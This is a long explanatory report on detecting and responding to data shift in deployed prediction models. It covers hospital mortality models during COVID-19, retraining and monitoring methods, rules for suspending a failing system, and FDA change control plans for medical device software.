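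The averages also hid serious declines in performance for some patient groups. The BNP change lowered ranking ability by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, enough to make a good model nearly useless for them. That would have justified suspending the model for these patients.

The pandemic result shows the same problem over time. The researchers found no shift when they pooled the whole period, but the daily test detected one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A hospital that ran only the pooled test at the end of the summer would have missed that shift.

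An alarm does not prove that predictions have become worse. The preprint calls a shift "harmful" if its P value is below 5%, but this only shows that the outputs differ. For patients aged 45 to 64, the outputs differed but the model's ranking ability did not fall. Tests for a fall in performance, rather than a change in inputs or outputs, directly check whether predictions have become worse.

Whether a model's performance has improved can depend on the measure used. When the researchers moved the model from community to academic hospitals, its ranking ability for younger patients rose by 0.07, but a measure that summarises precision across all thresholds fell by 0.26. The second measure may have fallen because fewer of these patients died, which lowers precision even if the model ranks patients just as well.

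*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* examines the link between shifts and performance in another set of mortality models, built on the MIMIC-IV hospital database. Performance fell when the switch to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes caused a major shift in the data. This is further evidence that a change in record-keeping can harm performance as much as a change in patients.

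### Moving a model to another kind of hospital

A hospital facing new conditions may be able to use data from another that has already faced them. The Toronto researchers tested something similar by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on data from the hospital that will use it. They changed only the network's final layer, so the model kept most of what it had learned.

In the journal version, training on all seven hospitals improved ranking ability by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Community hospitals gained 0.05 from a model trained on community hospitals alone, but results varied too much between runs for a difference of 0.01 to matter. In the preprint, by contrast, training on all seven made the model worse for community hospitals. In both versions, fine-tuning a model for each site's hospital type helped everywhere except Hospital 2.

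Subasri and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the exception. Hospital 2 had a veterans' wing, where patients in palliative care were less likely to die during their stay. Palliative care was 2.7 times less common among the patients who died at Hospital 2 but 6.3 times more common among those who died at Hospital 3. Palliative care patients therefore had very different outcomes at the two hospitals, which is concept drift between places. Hospital 2's best model was trained without Hospital 3's data.

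Adding more community hospital data during fine-tuning steadily lowered performance at academic hospitals, so more data can make a model worse. In a pandemic, a hospital could reasonably add cases from a city where the disease arrived earlier to its training data, but it should test the resulting model on its own patients before using it.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

The researchers compared four ways to run the model from March 2019 to August 2020:

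- A locked model never changed.
- Scheduled updating retrained the model at fixed intervals of between 7 and 60 days.
- Triggered updating on recent data retrained it after an alarm, using between 7 and 270 days of cases.
- Triggered cumulative updating also waited for an alarm but used every case so far.

Triggered updating performed better than scheduled updating, plausibly because a weekly schedule retrains the model even when conditions are stable. Retraining at those times can fit the model to random variation or remove something useful. But a schedule does not depend on the shift test, which can miss concept drift. A hospital could update after alarms and also check the model's accuracy at fixed intervals.

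The next table lists the settings the researchers tried for triggered updating.

| Setting | Options tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of recent data | 7 to 270 days | Best at 120 days; worse beyond about 180 |
| Delay between the newest data and the update | 0 to 120 days | Little loss up to 60 days |
| P value limit for an alarm | 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1% | Best at 1% |
| Cases in each test | 50 to 1,500 | Best at 1,000 |
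| Passes through the data during an update | 1, 5 or 10 | More passes led to worse performance over time |

The strict P value limit makes sense for a test that runs every day. The evaluation lasted 550 days, so a 5% limit would produce about 27 false alarms if nothing had changed, and a 1% limit would produce five or six. The false alarms would tend to come in clusters, because consecutive 14-day windows share 13 days of data.

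For the best settings, the journal version recommends "updating every 120 days" with data from the previous 60 days, which sounds like a schedule. The preprint's captions for the same experiments are clearer and give 120 days as the amount of data and 60 days as the delay.

The journal version reports that, during the pandemic, triggered updating improved ranking ability by 0.44 over the locked model. That number is almost certainly wrong. The maximum score is 1, so even if the updated model were perfect, the locked model would have scored only 0.56, barely better than guessing. The preprint also reports that updating helped, but its text gives no overall figure. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that updating improved the model, but not of the size of the improvement.

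### What the update would have contained in April 2020

The 60-day delay allows time for outcomes to occur and for staff to record them. It does little harm when conditions change slowly, but after a sudden shock it can make the update nearly useless.

If an alarm had gone off on 10 April 2020, the hospital, using 120 days of data and a 60-day delay, would have retrained its model on patients from 13 October 2019 to 10 February 2020, before the first wave. No update would have included patients from April until about the end of May. If retraining helped before then, it was probably by correcting for changes that had built up since 2018, when the original training data ended.

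A hospital with prompt records could shorten the delay, but not below 14 days, because it must wait that long to learn whether a patient died within two weeks. The update on 10 April would then include patients up to 27 March, when the wave was just starting. Until enough new cases have outcomes, the hospital needs another response, such as warning staff, changing the threshold or suspending the model. Subasri and colleagues note that the acceptable delay depends on whether a drift is gradual or sudden.

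### How a model forgets

Although recent cases are important, training only on them risks catastrophic forgetting, which *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift* (2025) defines as new information overwriting what a model had learned before. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce errors on the training cases. If those cases include few heart failure patients, the model can become much worse at predicting heart failure without any penalty.

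Suppose a very simple model has one weight, for low blood oxygen, and each missing percentage point of oxygen adds 2 points to the risk of death in heart failure and 6 points in COVID-19. The original model, trained before the pandemic, has a weight of 2. The hospital then retrains it on a ward where 90% of patients have COVID-19. If oxygen readings are similar in both groups, the best single weight is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6. The retrained model is nearly right for COVID-19 patients, but it adds almost three times as much risk as it should for heart failure patients, even though the relation between oxygen and death in heart failure hasn't changed.

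One pass through the data moves the weights part of the way towards 5.6, while ten passes may bring them close to it. More passes also give the model more opportunity to overfit, or memorise chance patterns in a small sample. The Toronto researchers found both problems when they trained for longer.

One remedy is replay, which mixes old cases into the new training data. If half the cases in the example came from before the pandemic, the best weight would be 3.8, which fits neither disease well. Adding the COVID-19 test result as an input would work better, because the model could then learn a separate weight for each disease.

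The choice of old cases to replay also matters. *Stable-Drift* (2025) tested replay on a model that looks for COVID-19 in lung scans and is moved between hospitals. Its method first retrains the model in the ordinary way, then finds the patients whose scans the model now represents most differently than before. It replays those scans, reasoning that the model is most likely to forget them. This reduced forgetting substantially compared with both ordinary fine-tuning and replaying random cases.

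Replay works only if the old cases are still correct, and *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift* criticises much of the research for assuming that they are. If a hospital replayed deaths from before the COVID-19 vaccines, the model would learn a risk that no longer exists. Cumulative updating has the same weakness, and a few weeks of new cases have little effect when combined with ten years of old ones. The hospital therefore has to decide which relationships in the data have changed, and a shift test on the model's outputs cannot identify them.

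In Toronto, retraining on all cases in the chosen period also worked better than retraining on only the cases the model had predicted correctly, or only those where it had predicted death. This is unsurprising, since the model still has much to learn from the cases it got wrong.

### When an alert changes the outcome

A model that works can also bias the data used to retrain it. Suppose 100 patients have readings that would normally mean a 30% risk of death, and the hospital sends an alert when predicted risk is above 25%. Doctors respond with early treatment, and 20 of the patients die. A model retrained on those records will predict a 20% risk for similar patients, which is too low for an alert.

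| Model version | Predicted risk | Alert sent? | Deaths per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | Yes | 20 |
| After first retraining | 20% | No | 30 |
| After second retraining | 30% | Yes | 20 |

In this example, every second version of the model does not give the warning that was saving ten lives, yet each version looks accurate on its training data. In a real hospital the cycle would be less regular, because doctors would notice some of these patients anyway and the training data would mix several periods. But frequent retraining makes the problem more likely, because more of the outcomes come from patients whose treatment the model influenced.

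Recording which patients had an alert, whether staff saw it and what they did next would help engineers estimate the risk without treatment. That estimate is still difficult because doctors treat the patients they are most worried about, but these records are a better start than just adding treatment as an input. The use of antibiotics in Epic's first sepsis model showed that adding treatment is not a complete solution.

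Cases in which nobody acted on the model are more useful. A hospital could create such cases by withholding some alerts at random, but this is hard to justify if the alerts save lives. A suspension produces similar data without a deliberate experiment. When Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alert but apparently kept calculating scores, the hidden scores could not affect treatment, so they did not distort the outcomes from those months.

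### Limits of a simulation on past records

The Toronto researchers could not observe this cycle because no doctor saw the model's predictions. They mention feedback loops as a risk but did not measure them. For the same reason, the study has no evidence that retraining saved lives or changed anyone's care. The journal version claims that its approach could prevent thousands of patients from being misclassified, but that is an extrapolation from the simulation.

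The researchers also appear to have chosen the best settings using the same 18 months in which they measured performance. They tried about two dozen options, so some may have looked best partly by chance. A hospital in 2019 would have had to choose without knowing that a pandemic was coming. A fairer test would fix the settings in advance and apply them to a later period, but the data end in August 2020, before the second wave and the vaccines.

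The simulation may also make the model look more accurate than it would be on a ward, because of how the researchers filled gaps in the records. They first carried earlier measurements forward, then filled the remaining gaps with later ones. If a patient's first troponin result came on the third day, the model might have used it for a prediction on the first day, which a live system could not do.

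The outcome label counts only deaths in hospital, a weakness that could matter more in an emergency. If a crowded hospital sends patients home earlier or moves them to a hospice, its records will miss some deaths, and a model retrained on those records would underestimate these patients' risk of dying. Engineers can follow patients after discharge, but those results take even longer to arrive.

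## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones and deciding when to stop

In Toronto, a shift test on a hospital model's outputs raised an alarm for patients aged 45 to 64, yet the model ranked those patients by risk as well as before. A hospital that suspended its model after every such alarm would often lose useful predictions needlessly. Researchers have since developed methods to detect harm, not just change, but these are too slow or too limited for the first hours of an attack. During those hours, the operator has to decide whether to stop the system with only a rough idea of how likely harm is.

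### One alert, three explanations

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of monitoring and stresses that many shifts do no harm and that some failures cause no detectable shift. In its main example, a website uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and page visits from younger users suddenly drop. The drop has at least three possible explanations, each calling for a different response.

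| Cause | Are the predictions still good? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign aimed at older shoppers temporarily changes the mix of visitors | Yes | Wait |
| A competitor's flash sale changes how young customers behave | No | Retrain |
| A change in data format and outdated inputs corrupt the records | No | Repair the data |

The alert is the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to check error logs, the marketing calendar and news about competitors to tell them apart. A wrong guess can make things worse. For example, retraining on corrupted records would build the errors into the model.

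### D3M: do equally good models still agree?

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, or D3M. It relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same old data about equally well. These models mostly agree on familiar cases, because the old data leave little room for different answers. On unfamiliar cases they may disagree, and then some of them must be wrong. D3M treats a rise in disagreement as a sign that the model in use may be failing. It works in four steps:

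1. Train the model so that its last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case. The average gives the normal prediction, and random draws from the range give alternative predictions.
2. Take a random batch of old cases that the model did not train on. Draw several sets of alternative predictions, count how often each set differs from the normal predictions, and record the highest rate.
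3. Repeat step 2 many times to find out how high this rate gets when nothing has changed.
4. Do the same with a batch of new cases. Raise an alarm if the highest rate falls in, say, the top 10% of the recorded rates.

Suppose three sets of alternative predictions differ from the normal ones for 2, 3 and 4 of 50 old patients. The recorded rate is 4 out of 50, or 8%. After many repeats, 90% of the recorded rates are below 12%. If the rate for a new batch of patients is 20%, the hospital gets an alarm. If the new patients are much older but the rate is only 9%, it gets no alarm, although a test on the inputs would probably have raised one.

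Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets in which a shift was known to make a model worse. The table shows how often D3M and two other methods detected the shift. Detectron is an earlier method that also uses disagreement, and the last column gives results for a version of the maximum mean discrepancy test that the Toronto researchers used.

| Data after the shift | New cases | D3M | Detectron | Discrepancy test |
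|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% | 9% |
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 50 | 69% | 82% | 27% |
| Newly collected photographs | 10 | 40% | 37% | 24% |
| Newly collected photographs | 50 | 74% | 83% | 5% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 10 | 89% | 97% | 42% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 50 | 99% | 96% | 69% |

D3M did much better than the discrepancy test and about as well as Detectron. Unlike Detectron, it does not need the original training data or have to train further models while the system is in use. But its results for heart patients varied widely. With 50 cases, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, so a single hospital could do far better or worse than 69%.

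The researchers also used hospital records to predict death within 14 days, the same task as in the Toronto study. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. They then trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more patients of other ages. Accuracy fell clearly, and D3M detected this about as well as the best other method. On these records, D3M's main benefit was therefore fewer false alarms.

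D3M has a mathematical guarantee, but only for an idealised version with two possible outcomes. If a shift is harmless, the false-alarm rate stays close to the limit the operator chose. Given enough cases, the method will very probably detect a harmful shift that raises the highest disagreement rate, though some harmful shifts do not raise it.

The guarantee also assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome has not changed, so it does not cover concept drift. The alternative predictions all come from data from before the change. If a new disease makes fever a much weaker sign of sepsis, they may all still agree that a feverish patient has sepsis, and all be wrong. This is a serious weakness after an attack, when people in the same situation may suddenly behave differently.

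### A few true labels and many cheap ones

To detect concept drift, an operator needs at least some true outcomes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe a way to manage with few of them. A second model labels a large number of cases cheaply, and a small set of true labels corrects its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate for each round is

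error rate = A + (B − C)

where A is the error rate on the large set according to the second model, B is the true error rate on the small set, and C is the error rate on the small set according to the second model.

Suppose the second model labels 1,000 cases and disagrees with the deployed model on 20% of them. Staff also find the true outcomes of 100 other cases. The deployed model was wrong in 25 of these but disagreed with the second model in only 18. The second model's labels therefore understate the error rate by about 7 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 20% + 7% = 27%.

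The 100 true labels alone would give an estimated error rate of 25%, with a standard error of 4.3 points. If the second model missed eight of the 25 real errors and reported one error that wasn't real, the standard error of the combined estimate would be about 3.2 points. The full method also gives the second model's labels less weight when they are poor.

The method then averages the estimates over all rounds since release, which gives the running error rate. It calculates a lower bound for this rate and an upper bound for the normal error rate before release. The operator gets an alarm when

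lower bound on running error > upper bound on normal error + tolerated increase

For example, if the normal error rate is at most 12% and the operator tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off once the lower bound passes 17%.

The bounds hold for all rounds at once, so the operator can check every day and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The daily test in the Toronto study applied its limit to each day separately, so false alarms would have added up. Zhang and colleagues set the overall limit at 25% in most experiments, which is lenient, but an operator could choose a lower one and accept slower alarms.

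This guarantee holds for any type of shift, including concept drift, and doesn't depend on the quality of the second model. But it requires true labels for some randomly chosen cases in every round. A hospital that confirmed diagnoses only for the patients its doctors were most worried about wouldn't meet this requirement.

The drawback is that the alarm comes late. In one experiment, researchers gradually added noise to images. The true running error rate passed the tolerated limit in round 600, and the alarm came around round 760. A method that used only true labels raised an alarm around round 800, and one that used none never did. In another experiment, they gave a language model harder questions. The error rate passed the limit in round 280, and the alarm came around round 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. Each round had one true label and 15 cases for the second model to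 label. If a hospital could confirm one outcome an hour, the second experiment's delay of 220 rounds would be about nine days.

The running average causes part of the delay. Suppose a model has had an error rate of 10% for 1,000 rounds, the limit is 15%, and an attack raises the error rate to 40%. Even if the operator knew every outcome immediately, the average would take 200 more rounds to reach 15%. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for lasting deterioration and point to other methods for sudden violations. An operator could restart the average after a known event, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

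### Recreating a shift with old cases

A third approach is to take old cases with known outcomes, change them to resemble the new data, and measure how well the model predicts them. It can be hard to know what to change, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* with a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded activity falls, people may be listening less, or a fault may have replaced some users' activity with zeros.

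They compared two existing ways to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real cases the model finds. Reweighting gives more weight to old customers who resemble the current ones, so it assumes the customers have changed. Optimal transport alters the recorded inputs and keeps the old outcomes, so it assumes the records have changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate, and the last column shows the error from assuming that the score has stayed the same.

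| What really happened | Reweighting | Optimal transport | Assume no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Half the records lost their activity data | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Each method works well only when its assumption is right. When both kinds of change occurred together, doing nothing was better than using either method. The researchers therefore recreate both, using the pipeline's own records of what failed. This generally improved the estimates in tests on real data with simulated faults. The approach could help an operator decide whether a fault is worth an urgent repair. But old cases can't show how people will behave in a situation those cases don't cover, so it is less useful for the direct effects of an attack.

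### What practitioners do

In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked people who run such systems how they deal with alerts. They held seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Participants described real incidents, including how they noticed them and found the cause.

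Detecting a change was usually easy. One participant said of the measurements, "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down." A national holiday can change sales in one country, and a campaign can affect new customers more than established ones. To find out whether a change mattered, teams asked analysts and other experts who knew what was happening in the business. Most teams did not record such events where the monitoring software could use them, so someone had to ask again after each alert.

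Teams also compared groups of customers. In one incident, predictions changed in every group, with more false positives in some and more missed cases in others. That suggested an internal fault, and the team traced it to a failure in another system that supplied its data. Participants in six of the seven sessions described problems with data quality, so an operator should check for a technical fault even when an attack seems to explain the change.

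One participant described how retraining can make a model worse when nobody checks whether a change will last. The model learns a pattern that a temporary event produced in the training data, and the pattern then disappears. Researchers have proposed describing disruptive events in advance so that software can recognise them, but none of the participants' teams used this in production.

The study relies on participants' accounts, which the researchers did not check against dashboards or incident records. Only two of the 37 participants were business staff; the rest were data scientists and engineers. The finding that engineers need experts to explain shifts therefore comes mostly from the engineers, and the study can't show how often the experts' explanations were right.

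### Gaps in monitoring practice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found similar problems on a larger scale. Its March 2026 report, by Rao and colleagues, drew on 87 papers and three workshops that included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

Some participants questioned whether organisations had measured normal performance before they started monitoring. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how far a system has deteriorated. Participants also wanted "deviation thresholds", which specify how large a change should lead to a review or a correction. Reliable true labels, trusted standards for monitoring tools, and enough qualified staff were also lacking. One participant asked how frequent interventions affect drift monitoring. Interventions complicate it because every correction changes the data that the next check uses.

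The report focuses on generative AI and collects opinions, so it does not show how common each gap is. But the focus groups described some of the same problems in banks and online shops, so these problems are less likely to be limited to one kind of system.

There is also little evidence that monitoring tools work in practice. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) found 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine evaluated it in a live system, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and 45 had no formal evaluation. The results above for D3M and prediction-powered monitoring also come from experiments outside live services. They are good evidence that the methods can work, but not that a hospital or an airline would make better decisions with them.

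### What an expert knows in the first hour

In the first hour of an attack, an expert's main advantage over software is knowing the cause. During the London Bridge attack, Uber's staff could learn from a police warning why so many people wanted cars, but the software could not infer the reason from the ride requests.

Knowing the cause of a shift helps an expert judge which of the system's assumptions no longer hold. A transport planner knows that a closed bridge makes normal journey times useless before late arrivals appear in the data. The planner may also know that no software update or large event was due that evening, which rules out two other explanations for the shift.

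After an event such as a terrorist attack, experts can often say which way a forecast is wrong long before they can say by how much, because they know much more about the direction of the effect than about its size or duration.

### When human adjustment helps

An adjustment makes a forecast more accurate if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size needed. If a forecast is 100 and actual demand turns out to be 80, any cut of less than 40 reduces the error. After a large shock, a rough guess can therefore be far off and still help. But if demand turns out to be 98, even a cut of 5 increases the error.

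Ito and Lee's estimates of US air traffic after September 2001 show how quickly the range of helpful forecast adjustments shrank. Traffic in October was about 14% below normal, so any cut of less than 28% would have improved an ordinary forecast. By February 2002 traffic was only 8% below normal, and a planner who still applied September's cut of 32% would have had a worse forecast than one who had never adjusted it.

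Adjustment should therefore help most when the shock is large and its cause is obvious, and hurt when people react to small random changes or leave a correction in place too long. The evidence is limited and mixed. Prompt adjustments helped in the revenue management tests, but the financial analysts of September 2001 badly misjudged the size of the change in airline results, even though they got the direction right. Meta kept its lowered thresholds in place for more than two months. United did not report how turning off its forecasts affected revenue, so outsiders cannot tell whether its staff did better than the software.

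The safest practice is to give each adjustment an expiry date and record what the system would have predicted without it. Once the outcomes are known, the operator can check whether the adjusted or unadjusted predictions were more accurate.

### A rule for suspending the system

An operator who can't be sure whether a shift is harmful can still compare expected costs. Suppose running the system costs 50 a day if the shift is harmful and 10 a day if it is not, and the fallback costs 20 a day in either case. The units could be thousands of pounds or hours of extra work. If p is the chance that the shift is harmful, the expected daily cost of running on is

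50p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 40p

This is more than 20 when p is above 25%. The operator should therefore suspend the system when the chance of harm exceeds 25%, well before harm is more likely than not. In general,

suspend when p > (fallback cost − cost if harmless) / (cost if harmful − cost if harmless)

The next table shows how the answer changes with the assumed losses. In the last two rows, a harmful shift also brings a 10% chance each day of an irreversible harm, such as a death, counted as a loss of 1,000. This adds 100 to the expected daily loss from keeping the system running during a harmful shift.

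| Situation | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful | Fallback cost | Suspend above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 50 | 20 | 25% |
| Worse fallback | 10 | 50 | 30 | 50% |
| Much worse fallback | 10 | 50 | 40 | 75% |
| Irreversible harm possible | 10 | 150 | 20 | 7% |
| The fallback can also cause it (1% chance a day) | 10 | 150 | 30 | 14% |

A poor fallback is a reason to keep a system running, and possible irreversible harm from the system is a reason to stop it early. Weighing both matters most in hospitals, where turning off an alert can also lead to a death. An operator who counts only the deaths the software might cause will suspend it too readily.

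Two of the earlier cases fit this rule. United lost little by using its fallback while its planes were mostly empty, so even a small chance of harm from the forecasts justified turning them off. Facebook's fallback after Christchurch would have been worse than the failing classifier, so suspending the classifier would not have been justified, however likely it was to cause harm.

Taking longer to find out whether a shift is harmful doesn't change the 25% figure, because each extra day repeats the same expected costs for each option. But it does make a wrong choice more expensive. If confirmation takes 30 days, running the system with a harmful shift for that time costs 900 more than using the fallback, while suspending it unnecessarily costs an extra 300.

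Slow confirmation does change the figure if switching to the fallback has its own cost. Suppose the operator has to call in extra staff for the switch, at a one-time cost of 30. If confirmation takes D days, the operator should suspend when p is above (10 + 30/D)/40.

| Days until confirmation | Suspend above |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never worthwhile |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 30 | 28% |

If the answer will arrive tomorrow, switching isn't worthwhile. The figure gets closer to 25% as the wait gets longer. An operator who prepares the fallback in advance can also switch more easily, which makes a short suspension worthwhile during an attack.

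The costs are also estimates. If a harmful shift in the original example could cost anywhere from 30 to 90 a day, the figure could be anywhere from 50% (at 30) to 12.5% (at 90). A team can narrow that range more calmly before an emergency than during one, which would give it the kind of threshold the workshop participants wanted.

### Combining an alarm with expert judgement

The rule needs a value for p, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule by combining an alarm with an expert's estimate, since neither is enough alone. Suppose a monitor detects 74% of harmful shifts, as D3M did with 50 photographs, and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. The chance of a harmful shift might be 5% in an ordinary week, but an expert might put it at 30% on the day of an attack.

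| | Chance of harm beforehand | After an alarm | If there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 5% | 28% | 1.5% |
| Day of an attack | 30% | 76% | 11% |

With the original costs, the operator should suspend the system after an alarm in either situation, though in the ordinary week the chance of harm is only just above the limit. If there is no alarm on the day of the attack, the chance of harm is 11%, which is low enough to keep running. But if the harm could be irreversible and the fallback were safe, the limit would be 7%, and the operator should suspend that day even without an alarm.

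This calculation assumes that the monitor can detect the kind of shift the attack has caused. If the attack has changed how people behave in a given situation, D3M may be no more likely to raise an alarm than on an ordinary day. The absence of an alarm is then no evidence of safety, and the chance of harm remains at the expert's estimate of 30%. With the original costs, the operator should suspend the system even without an alarm.

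## Releasing a retrained model without interrupting the service

An operator eventually has to replace a failing model with a retrained version, whether or not it suspended the model first, and the new version may be worse. In the United States, medical device makers can prepare for this by describing future changes to a model, and the tests each change must pass, before the regulator authorises the device. Writing the tests early makes it harder to lower the standard in a hurry, but the company has to guess which changes it will need.

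### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before companies may sell them. A company generally has to apply again if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can be such a change. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews the planned changes together with the device, so the company can make them later without a new application.

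The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, it also covers when a change still needs a new application. It replaced an edition of December 2024 with the same title. Both editions ask for three parts:

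- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including which test results count as a pass.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and combined.

The 2024 edition illustrates the limits with invented devices. One is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the company can release a version retrained to reduce false alarms, provided that the share of unstable patients it detects falls by no more than a set margin. But if the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the company can't advertise this without a new application, because the plan contained no test for it. The table gives more of FDA's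 examples.

| Change | Possible under the plan? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on new data to detect more misplaced feeding tubes | Yes |
| Accept skin images from other phones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Yes |
| Improve ventilator advice for one group of existing patients at particular hospitals | Yes |
| Accept images from a heat-sensing camera that the plan does not mention | No |
| Give patients a skin-image tool designed for doctors | No |
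| Use the feeding-tube software to find collapsed lungs as well | No |

The FDA recommends that a company's plan contain a small number of specific, testable changes, all of which must keep the device within its intended use. The plan should also commit the company to leaving out any change that fails its tests if the company cannot resolve the cause. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A company that makes a significant change outside its plan will probably need a new application, and releasing the change without one can lead to a seizure or an injunction.

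### Fibresolve, a device with an authorised plan

Fibresolve analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes its output as additional information for deciding whether to refer a patient. FDA (2025) lists the clearance of Fibresolve with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) on 7 November 2025, with a public summary. FDA's clearance letter confirms that the decision included the plan.

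Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe an update to Fibresolve made under such a plan. They date the plan to the original authorisation, which does not match the FDA's entry for 2025. The first version used only the scan. The second adds a new model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out), and combines its result with the old model's. If these details are missing, the software uses the old model alone, as it did for 29 of the 300 test patients.

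Both versions analysed the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients whom it correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The plan required evidence that the second version was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the first on either measure, and the second version passed easily. It is much less certain that the second version is better. The two versions gave different answers for only ten patients, and these totals imply that the second was right for eight of them. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

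This is good evidence that a company can use a plan to make a modest improvement safely, although some of the authors work for Imvaria, which makes Fibresolve. It is not evidence about updating a model after a shock, because the company trained the new model on the same group of patients as the old one, and the test cases date from 2005 to 2018, before COVID-19.

### Can a plan cover a shock nobody foresaw?

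A plan doesn't have to name a particular shock, because the 2024 guidance mentions observed drift, whatever its cause, as a possible trigger for retraining. A company could plan to retrain a sepsis model on the latest six months of data whenever its precision stays below 10% for four weeks. It could also plan separate updates for particular hospitals, which would help if an attack affected only one city.

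This works if the model can learn the new conditions from its existing inputs. In the oxygen readings example, the best remedy was to add the patient's COVID-19 test result, and nobody in 2019 could have written a test protocol for that input. The FDA allows some new inputs, such as age, but a plan to add "any relevant new laboratory test" would probably be too vague for the agency to assess.

An emergency can also make the planned tests impossible. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in its protocol. It needs a new application even though the FDA had already accepted the change itself. Fibresolve's test relied on surgical tissue for 94.7% of patients, and a company that needed new cases of that kind in April 2020 could easily have had the same problem, because hospitals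 were cancelling operations.

A company can use a plan written in advance even when it did not foresee the cause of the change, but only if it foresaw the remedy and can still run the tests.

### Keep the old version and the fallback ready

Operators outside medicine can follow much the same procedure without a regulator. The first step is to prepare a rollback, a return to the previous version. The operator needs the old weights, the old threshold and the software that prepared the inputs, because an old model may not be able to read data in a new format. Rehearsing the rollback will reveal such problems and show how long the switch takes.

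If an ordinary update goes wrong, the operator can safely return to the previous version. After an attack, that version may be the one that failed, so the operator also needs the fallback and should keep it available until the new version has proved reliable.

### Choose the data, then test on old and new conditions

The Toronto experiments showed how much the choice of training period matters. Whatever period the operator chooses, some cases should be set aside for testing before training begins, and the people building the model should not see them. When conditions are changing, the test cases should be more recent than the training cases. If the operator picks them at random, cases from the same days end up in both sets, and the model performs better in testing than it will in use.

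The operator should report results for old and new conditions separately. For example, retraining might lower a model's error rate from 20% to 8% in cases affected by an attack but raise it from 5% to 9% in ordinary cases.

| Share of cases affected by the attack | Old model's errors | Retrained model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9% |
| 25% | 8.75% | 8.75% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| All | 20% | 8% |

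The retrained model is better only while more than a quarter of cases are affected. Once conditions return to normal, the operator should switch back to the old model, which is another reason to keep it.

The FDA also wants each update compared with both the original device and the latest version. If an operator compares only with the latest version and accepts a loss of up to two percentage points each time, performance can fall by ten points over five updates even though each one passes its test.

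### Run the new model in shadow

In a shadow run, the new model makes predictions on live cases, but nobody acts on those predictions. The old model or the fallback continues to handle the cases. A shadow run can reveal crashes, slow answers and missing inputs that did not show up in tests on stored data.

Both models also score the same cases, so fewer cases are needed to compare them. Suppose the old model's error rate is 5% and the new one's is 7%. If they mostly fail on the same cases, the new model alone might be wrong in 3% of cases and the old model alone in 1%. About 780 cases would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If their errors were unrelated, it would take about 2,200. Testing the models on two separate groups of patients would take about 4,400 patients in total.

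But a shadow run can't show how people respond to the new model, because they don't see its output. It can't show whether nurses would tire of the model's alerts, for example, or whether Uber's drivers would move towards the fares it sets. The old model's alerts can also distort the comparison, because they may prompt early treatment that prevents an illness the shadow model correctly predicted.

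### Release in stages

In a staged release, the new version handles a small share of live cases, then more if it performs well. The operator should normally assign people at random and keep each person on one version, so that a patient's risk score doesn't jump whenever the software switches models. Assigning individual riders at random works less well for ride prices, because a fare offered to one rider affects the drivers available to others. Comparing whole districts or periods is better in that case.

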